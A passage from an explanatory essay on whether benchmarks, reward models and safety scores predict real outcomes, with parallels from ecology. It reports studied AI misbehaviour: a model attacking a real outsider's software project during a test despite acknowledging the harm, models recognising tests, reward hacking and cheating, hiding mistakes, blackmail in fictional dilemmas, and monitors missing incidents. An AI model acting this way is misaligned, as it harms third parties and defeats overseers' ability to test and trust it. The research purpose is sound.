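| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
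| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used their normal sources chose the right level of care about as often as those who used a model, but their odds of naming relevant conditions were 1.76 times as high.

The models' advantage disappeared in the conversations. A relevant condition came up in 66 to 73 per cent of them, compared with about 95 per cent when the models read the full scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 people left important information out of their first message. People also often failed to pick out the right suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them relevant, and the share was only slightly higher in people's final answers. The scoring may have widened the gap between the models and the people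 using them, since one relevant condition was enough for a correct answer and people named only 1.3 conditions on average.

Bean and colleagues also tested whether a medical benchmark could have predicted these results. They selected 236 medical exam questions from MedQA that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios. A model's score on the questions matching a scenario had little relation to how well people did when they used that model in that scenario. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent while fewer than 20 per cent of the people using it answered correctly. Noise could explain part of this weak relation, because each scenario had only 6 to 40 matching questions. For a model with a true accuracy of 80 per cent, a score on six questions has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

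The simulated patients were a poor substitute for people, even though their results were highly consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care in all ten attempts or in none. Where simulated patients did 10 points better, real people did only about 2 to 3 points better. How well simulated patients named conditions was unrelated to how well real people did.

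The study has important limits. The participants were not ill, and the researchers collected the data in 2024 with models that developers have since replaced. Newer models may ask better questions. With only three models, the study also cannot show whether general capability predicts how much a model helps people. But it shows that a model can score nearly perfectly on a task without measurably helping the people who use it for that task.

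### Do accurate reward models train better models?

Developers also use scores to train models. A reward model gives each answer a number meant to reflect its quality. Developers train one on pairs of answers in which a person or program has marked the better one, then use it in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the language model's answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones.

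The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, or how often it scores the better answer higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made this test harder by comparing one correct answer with three wrong ones for most of its 1,865 prompts. It also checked whether accuracy predicted results in both uses.

Scores on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, predicted how well those models performed in best-of-N sampling, where a reward model picks the best of several answers. In the test, 113 reward models each chose from 16 answers to every question on seven benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation between their RewardBench 2 scores and their average results was 0.87. Larger reward models tended to score higher on RewardBench 2, and the correlation does not control for size, so some of it may reflect general capability.

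Accuracy was a much weaker predictor for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of one language model, then averaged each copy's results on nine benchmarks. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced language models of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results because developers had built them from a different base model than the language model being trained, or had trained them on different kinds of prompts.

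Best-of-N sampling closely resembles the test because the reward model picks from a fixed set of answers in both. Reinforcement learning changes the answers during training, so the reward model must score text that may be unlike anything in the test. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reviews earlier research that similarly found that high accuracy on familiar data does not guarantee good behaviour after training.

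Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose one reward model gives a good answer 0.9 and a bad one 0.1, while another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly, so their accuracy is the same. In a simple training algorithm, the size of each adjustment depends on how far an answer's score is from the average. That distance is 0.4 for the first reward model and 0.01 for the second, so the language model would learn 40 times more slowly from the second unless the algorithm rescaled the scores.

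*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (2025) tested this idea by building reward models that differed in both accuracy and the spread of their scores, then using each to train a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. According to Malik and colleagues, it found that both accuracy and spread affect the result of training. A developer can measure the spread before training, with little compute, by having the reward model score several of the language model's answers to each prompt.

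### Do benchmarks at least rank models correctly?

A common defence of benchmarks is that they rank models correctly even if their scores are too high. That may be enough for someone who only wants the best available model. Freiesleben and Zezulka find good support for this defence in research on ImageNet, the photograph-sorting benchmark. When researchers collected a new set of images by the original method, models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse but stayed in the same order. In another study, the ranking of 16 models carried over almost perfectly to other sets of images.

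In those comparisons, the models' basic task was still to classify images. The case for using test scores to predict performance is weaker when the outcome involves a different task.

| Score | Outcome | Models compared | How well the order carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Sorting other images | 16 | Almost perfectly |
| RewardBench 2 | Picking the best of 16 answers | 113 | Well (correlation 0.87) |
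| RewardBench 2 | Quality of the model after training | 17 | Poorly, except for very weak reward models |
| Commonsense benchmarks | Eight related language tasks | 23 | Poorly for most tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | Acceptance by maintainers | 5 | Unclear |
| Naming conditions alone | Naming them in conversations with people | 3 | Unclear |

The last two comparisons include too few models to settle whether test scores predict performance elsewhere, but both contain results that suggest they may not. Claude 4 Opus passed noticeably more of SWE-bench Verified's tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but METR found little increase in the share of problems for which maintainers accepted the model's patch. In the medical study, Command R+ was the worst of the three models at naming a relevant condition when working alone. It mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversations with people, although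 the difference between the models could be due to chance.

Rankings are also easier to get right when the models differ greatly. In *One Capability or Many?*, release date explained about half of the variation in the general factor, so a benchmark that accurately ranks models released over several years may be little help in comparing two released in the same month.

A test can even rank methods in the wrong order. Links between pages are extremely useful for web search, but Thomas and colleagues recall that several teams in an early series of web search evaluations tried using them and concluded that they didn't help or made results worse. The evaluations used tasks and standards of relevance that did not represent what people wanted from web search.

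Many decisions also depend on how good a model is, not just on whether it is better than other models. A health service deciding whether to offer patients a chatbot needs to know whether it would help them more than the sources they already use. None of the three models in Bean and colleagues' study did, and even a perfect ranking of them would not have shown this.

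## Can a safety score be validated when the harm is rare or has not happened?

Investigators need cases in which an outcome occurred to check whether a score predicts it. Murtaugh had 52 waters with acid episodes, but nobody has a comparable collection of AI models that caused disasters. Developers and regulators still use safety scores, which record how often a model misbehaves in tests, to judge how likely severe harm is.

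### What a perfect test result can show

Suppose a model completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. If people then use the model 100 million times, that result is compatible with up to 300,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but the test cannot show that. A tester would need about 300 million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one expected failure in 100 million uses.

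Repeated runs of one scenario may not be independent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran Anthropic's Opus 5.5 through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, three times each. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model never attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider. If the 300 runs were independent, the upper bound on the rate of such attempts would be 1 per cent. If the three runs of each scenario always had the same result, there would be only 100 independent trials, and the bound would be 3 per cent.

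The same reasoning applies to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models working as coding assistants. The result is encouraging, but it does not mean the rate of sabotage is zero.

### Test prompts are not a random sample of use

The bound applies only to the population from which the trials came. Testers usually choose prompts that are difficult or likely to provoke a failure. This helps them find problems, but it means the failure rate in a test is not an estimate of the rate in use. The rate in use could be lower, because most users ask for ordinary things, or higher, because some users do things that no tester thought of.

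In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used an LLM judge to match 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks to the capabilities and tendencies listed in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research. These capabilities are central to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Only 0.4 per cent of the questions related to that risk, and most of those were philosophy exam questions about ethical theories.

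*Measurement Without Validity* overstates this gap by describing it as extending across all public benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues examined six general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and bias, such as MMLU and BBQ. They did not examine the specialised tests that developers and government institutes run for dangerous behaviour. Their finding is a good reason not to treat a high MMLU score as evidence of safety, but it does not show that nobody tests for loss of control.

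The judge's accuracy on the missing categories is also uncertain. It agreed with experts at a kappa of 0.75 when identifying capabilities in a sample of 597 questions. But if the benchmarks contain almost no questions about evading oversight, the sample probably had none either, so the kappa is little evidence that the judge would recognise one.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can test predictions of less severe misbehaviour against what they observe after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After release, the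 researchers applied the same grader to the new model's real conversations.

One study compared replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. Where both methods applied and the frequency of a misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time. The usual test was right 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. The comparison covered only prohibited content, such as sexual material, but it is rare direct evidence of how poorly a safety score can predict a model's behaviour in use.

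Replay predicted the size of a rate less well. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of that may arise because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing the outcomes, replay was no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

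The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix. Even if they do, the same grader produced both the predictions and the outcomes, so any misbehaviour it fails to detect is missing from both.

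Replay can also miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose every failure occurs in a recognisable kind of conversation that makes up one in 1,000. Testing 30,000 of these without a failure would suggest an overall rate of at most about one in 10 million. Random sampling would need 30 million conversations to show the same. Testing fewer conversations this way depends on knowing where the failures occur, and new abilities may create failures in conversations that earlier users never had.

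### Knowing that an act is harmful

Asking a model what it thinks of an action would be much easier than observing what it does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an opportunity to compare the two after a cybersecurity test it ran in July 2026, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

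Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation. They inserted up to 16 clarifications into the model's summary of its work so far, indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it, at the same point, whether continuing would harm a real person.

The clarifications changed the model's answers but did not stop it from attacking. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often than not that the attack was harmful and outside its task. When given all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 runs in 25.

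Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often continued after stating that the attack would harm someone. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found a clear mismatch between what models said and did in just three models. Mythos 5 would have received credit for its correct answers on a test that asked models to identify harmful acts, but those answers did not predict what it did. This may be because its safety training worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not test this without details of the training.

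The institute's 100 simulated scenarios also let it observe the model's behavior directly. Each scenario gave the model a legitimate target and an opportunity to attack an outsider instead.

| Model | Runs | Attempted the final step of an attack | Main reason given for stopping earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
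| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might behave differently if an attack were easier. However, this explanation comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not show what actually caused their behavior.

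### When a model recognises a test

A test predicts how a model will behave in real use only if the model behaves similarly in both, and models can often tell them apart. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and decide whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of those from real use. Obvious clues included exam-style questions. Replayed conversations were much closer to real use because they began with real users' messages.

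If a model can recognise safety tests, it can score better than a safer model that cannot. Suppose model A misbehaves in 5 per cent of risky situations in use, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. Its measured rate is 0.5 per cent. Model B misbehaves in 2 per cent of risky situations and never recognises a test, so its measured rate is 2 per cent. A buyer who relied on the test would choose the more dangerous model, and repeating the test would give the same wrong ranking.

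Something similar could be happening in the institute's results. Anthropic's newer models attacked less than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that they were in a test of their alignment (whether they act as people intend) much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests.

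Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one moved its performance in opposite directions. The effect of recognition therefore depends on what the model infers the test is for, so evaluators cannot correct for it by adding a fixed amount to every score.

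A model may also misbehave because it thinks no real person is involved. Mythos 5 wrongly described a real person as simulated, often on grounds that did not support the conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that its surroundings are simulated.

### Do milder failures predict worse ones?

Minor misconduct is common enough to measure, and it can stand in for severe misconduct if models that do less of one also do less of the other. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, makes this argument about reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes the company's view that cheating when the stakes are low indicates bigger problems when they are higher.

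Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker compares AI models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the rate of cheating across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due only to Gray Swan's choice of scenarios, so it is good evidence that Gemini 3.8 Flash would also cheat more in new scenarios of the same kind.

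Small gaps between models are less informative. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1 per cent of the time, 3.3 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. If the 25 scenarios count equally, always cheating in just one of them adds 4 points to a model's average, which is more than that gap. Rerunning the same scenarios would make the averages more precise but would not show whether the models would rank in the same order in other scenarios.

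The rates also do not measure how often a model cheats in ordinary work, which depends on how often it has the opportunity. Gray Swan points out that agents get such opportunities many times a day. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of cheating at each opportunity, it would have a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

A good result on one hazard does not guarantee a good result on another. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for avoiding cheating, but two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, were best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

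How often an agent commits even one kind of misconduct can depend more on the circumstances than on the model. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes tests in which agents chose between a safe method that kept failing and a harmful shortcut that worked. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest misuse rate without pressure, at 2.2 per cent. Its rate rose to 10.5 per cent under maximum pressure, and to 40.3 per cent when the harmful tool also had an innocent-sounding name.

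Mild and severe misconduct can change in opposite directions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes wrote instructions to itself to hide mistakes or misconduct. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, monitors detected this in 2.15 per cent of the model's work summaries during training, but in only 0.27 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's. A developer who tracked only this milder misconduct would have recorded an eightfold improvement. In the institute's simulated scenarios, however, the rate of attempted attacks rose from 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is imperfect, because GPT-6 Astra said in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and two models are too few to establish a general relation.

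### What incidents can add

A real incident shows that a model can cause a certain kind of trouble outside a planned scenario, but not how often this happens. When OpenAI published six reports of misconduct, it warned that they did not reflect how often misconduct occurs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing Axios, says that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of them unpublished and not known to have caused tangible harm. Nobody can turn that number into a rate without knowing how many tasks the companies searched and how well they searched them.

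Complete records allow a better estimate. Anthropic searched past transcripts for cases like four known incidents in which Claude models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but with only four known cases, the 95 per cent lower bound on the search's sensitivity is 47 per cent (0.05^(1/4)). The search could therefore miss about half of such incidents, and more if unknown cases are harder to spot.

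Researchers can also turn an incident into a test. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic replayed the UK incident from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The 83 per cent applies only once the model has reached that point, and many runs never do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions of any kind in 9 of 43 runs in the original testing. Another model might never reach the situation in the replay, or might misbehave in a way that the replay does not test.

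### Warnings and clearance

An unvalidated safety score can still be useful as a warning. One failure in a test proves that the model will fail that way in at least one setting, and investigators can read the record to see why. Some scores also help compare models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better results in its tests tended to do better in real use, even though the tests overstated their misconduct. Because tests can overstate misconduct, a bad score can justify an investigation but shouldn't be read as an estimate of harm. A false alarm usually wastes some time, but waiting for a validated score would mean waiting for the harm to occur.

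Using a good score to clear a model for release requires knowing how often the test misses a dangerous model, which nobody can estimate without a set of models known to be dangerous. The tests may also omit the relevant situation, the model may recognise that it is being tested, or its developer may have trained it to pass. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites an earlier Anthropic model whose most concerning behaviour emerged only after a 24-hour review, during monitored use inside the company. It argues that testing before release remains necessary but that control should depend more on gradual release, monitoring and repeated authorisation.

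A developer could fairly defend considering test scores because every release decision relies on incomplete evidence, and refusing to act on the scores would leave only guesswork. A gradual release can supply some of the missing evidence. If a model completes 1 million monitored uses with no detected failures, and the monitor catches every failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 per million. If the monitor catches only half, the bound doubles to about 6 per million. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an incident that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem justified.

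Those bounds would still allow 300 or 600 failures over the next 100 million similar uses. That many failures may be acceptable if each is a rude reply, but not if each could kill many people.

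## Does a proxy stay valid once people or models are rewarded for raising it?

A validation study shows how a proxy was related to an outcome at the time. That relation can weaken or reverse once people use the proxy to make selections, set pay or train models. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his 1975 remark that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to *Building less-flawed metrics*, the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have noticed the problem first, when he saw people exploiting the metrics used to judge them.

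The relation between a proxy and its outcome can fail in several ways. Anyone who picks the highest scores is partly picking errors that happened to raise them. Pressure to raise the score can push it beyond the range in which the relation was measured. People can also raise the score in ways that don't affect the outcome.

### Selecting on noise

Suppose habitat scores have an average of 50 and a reliability of 0.7, and a buyer picks a site that scored 60. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, then

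expected true score = mean + reliability × (observed score − mean) = 50 + 0.7 × 10 = 57

The site scored 10 points above the mean, but its expected true score is 7 above, so a second survey would give 57 on average, even though nobody cheated and the site did not change. This is regression to the mean, and it also raises low scores. Sites that scored 40 would average 43 next time, so a landowner who enrolled only low-scoring sites in a scheme that pays for improvement could be paid for an average gain of 3 points per site without improving any of them.

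Repeating a survey can expose only the error that raters do not share. Proxy A, described earlier, had a reliability of 0.9, but only 20% of its variance tracked the outcome. If an item scores 10 points above the mean, a second rater would on average score it 9 points above, but only 2 of the original 10 points would be expected to track the outcome.

If bell-curve noise is the only problem, a higher score still means a better expected outcome, though the expected improvement is smaller than the difference in scores. Extreme errors can break that link. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when very large errors are common enough relative to very large true values, the score and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. For a simpler example, suppose true scores lie between 20 and 80 and one survey in 1,000 contains a typing error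 that adds 100 points. In a list of 10,000 sites, the ten or so highest scores would all contain typing errors.

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also found that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best score, which favours variants that scored well by chance. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

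The margins of error on the two identical copies imply a standard error of about 11 points for each. The best of 27 identical copies would therefore score about 22 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked for a company with models on the leaderboard, also simulated variants that differed in quality. The paper puts the gain from picking the top scorer at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, and these figures are hard to reconcile. Part of any such gain would be real, because the highest-scoring variant is usually one of the better ones. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score. Retesting the winner with new votes would also remove the part of the gain that is due to luck.

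### Reward models pushed too far

An ecologist can avoid using an equation outside its range, as Foest and colleagues did with very high seed counts. A developer who trains a language model to raise a score has less control over this, because training changes the answers being scored.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true ("gold") score. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the large model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

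The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from the original ones. The constant α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β is how fast that gain erodes. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this equation using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels made the decline smaller.

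Ordinary noise cannot explain a fall in actual quality, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy would keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length had stopped helping.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 era. The gold score itself came from a model, so the experiments could not measure how that score differed from what people want. Researchers have since found the same rise and fall in other settings, including methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024).

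LLM judges have the same weakness when developers train against them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to satisfy rubrics. One judge decided which criteria each answer met, and at regular intervals three stronger judges checked the criteria the model had newly gained credit for. The table shows the share of this new credit that all three rejected.

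| Judge used in training | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credit rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel 83 per cent of the time on answers from a model that had not yet trained against the judge. An evaluator who knew only that figure would not have expected most of the new credit to be wrong, but training favoured whatever answers the judge overrated. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this with a version of the three-part model in which hacking occurs when training pressure builds up on the bias.

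The better judge reduced the problem but could not correct for flaws in the rubric. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

### Do people game biodiversity scores?

The Red List Index summarises the extinction risk of groups of species, using assessments by the International Union for Conservation of Nature. Newton (2011), in *Implications of Goodhart's Law for monitoring global biodiversity loss*, argues that making such an index a policy target could influence where conservation money goes and how assessors classify species. *Green Plants in the Red* considers a version of the index that uses a sample of several thousand plant species to represent all plants. Conservationists could raise this index by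 helping only the sampled species, but the paper argues that the sample's size, variety and worldwide coverage reduce this risk.

Sellers of biodiversity credits have a more direct financial interest. Businesses can buy these credits, each of which certifies a measured benefit to nature. *What is a unit of nature?* (Wauchope, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the methods for issuing them. Many of these methods express each measurement as a share of a target, such as the number of species expected in an intact habitat, so a lower target makes the same improvement look larger. If a site goes from 15 species to 18, its score rises from 50 to 60 per cent with a target of 30, but from 75 to 90 per cent with a target of 20. If each percentage point earns one credit per hectare, the lower target yields 15 credits per hectare instead of 10.

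Wauchope and colleagues also warn of "commodifying noise", which means issuing credits for measurement error and natural fluctuations. Only a few of the methods they reviewed included any attempt to allow for this. Salamanca Leon and colleagues similarly found that assessment error can create apparent gains in the English metric.

All this shows that people have an incentive to game the measure, but not that they do so. Newton and *Green Plants in the Red* describe what could happen. Wauchope and colleagues say gaming has been a problem in carbon markets and earlier biodiversity offset schemes, but they cite other work for this and do not measure how often people manipulate habitat scores.

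Honest error can inflate a gain, so an inflated gain does not prove gaming either. A better test would be to have independent ecologists, who did not know what the developer needed, rescore a random sample of sites before and after construction. Noise would be the likely explanation if the developers' ecologists erred equally in both directions, but incentives would be more likely if they tended to score sites too low before construction and too high afterwards.

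### Training on cases like the test

AI developers can study this more directly, because they control what a model learns. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce misconduct by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where the model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often it misbehaved after different kinds of extra training. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model processes.

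| Extra training | Tokens | Misconduct in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, showing good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test nearly eliminated misconduct in the test but did not reduce it in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did better in the audits, using about 1/28 as much data as the largest set of similar dilemmas. Similarly, among released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

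Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why behaviour is right can work better than demonstrating it. The test results support this, since adding ethical reasoning to similar dilemmas cut misconduct from 15 to 3 per cent. It is less clear that the reasoning caused the improvement in the audits, because the advice data also put the user, rather than the model, in the dilemma. The audits are themselves proxies and, as Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge, may miss some kinds of harmful behaviour.

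### Models that learn what the grader wants

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, but warned that later models might be able to. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards a compact way of writing loops in computer code, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. Then

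grader gap = share of compact loops when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers ordinary loops

If the shares were 80 and 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 points. A model unaffected by either preference would have a gap near zero, and one that followed the other authority would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. The gap tended to grow in later versions, while comparisons between two authorities other than the grader changed much less. In a test where finishing the task meant breaking a promise, what the model thought the grader rewarded affected the late version's honesty far more than the early version's. To check the method, they measured a model that other researchers had trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified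 model.

The evidence comes from one run, and a released model would also have had safety training. But the run shows how a good score can stop predicting behavior outside the test. A model that values honesty and one that expects the grader to reward honesty can score the same on an honesty test but behave differently when nobody is grading them.

### What the countermeasures cost

**Hidden tests** stop developers from training on the exact questions, and an unannounced second survey can protect habitat scores in a similar way. The audits in Kutasov and colleagues' study were useful because the training data did not resemble them. However, outsiders cannot check the quality of hidden questions, and evaluators have to replace any that leak. If a developer repeatedly uses a hidden test to choose between models, the winning score will again be partly luck. Secrecy also doesn't help much against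 a model that can predict which answers a grader is likely to reward.

It is harder to raise several proxies than one without improving the outcome, provided that their errors differ. But several proxies cost more to measure, and somebody has to decide how to combine them. Wauchope and colleagues point out that in a simple average, a rise in the number of species can offset the decline of a rare one. Rules can forbid such trade-offs, but Wauchope and colleagues think these rules are probably too complex for credit schemes. Setting a minimum for every measure would be simpler, but a good site could then fail because of noise in a single measure.

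**Rotating items** can take little extra work. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly left out some of a rubric's criteria at each training step, which required no extra grading. With about half the criteria left out, the score that a stronger judge gave to answers to science questions still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without rotation. Rotating the items in a test, or the species in a Red List sample, also makes scores harder to compare over time, because a change may come from the new items. Keeping some items the same allows a comparison, but people can then target those items.

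**Periodic revalidation** means measuring the outcome again after the proxy has become a target. It is the only one of these methods that directly tests whether the relation still holds, and developers can use it to decide when to stop training. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, the stronger judge's score peaked at about step 240 of 600, while the training judge's score continued to rise. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so they used it only every 20 steps. It was still a proxy for medical experts or patients, whose time would cost much more.

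Fresh data also has diminishing returns. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model on new labels k times adds a gain proportional to log k, so going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from two to four. Retraining does not remove the effect of selecting on noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 1 million would raise the gain by only about 41 per cent. For a restored habitat, time is a constraint as well as money, because the plants and animals may take decades to arrive.

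## Can a few direct measurements correct a cheap proxy?

When it is impractical to measure the outcome everywhere, people can measure it in a small random sample and use those measurements to correct the proxy's average. Wildlife biologists have argued for decades about when an animal count needs such a correction. People who use LLM judges now face the same problem and apply closely related methods.

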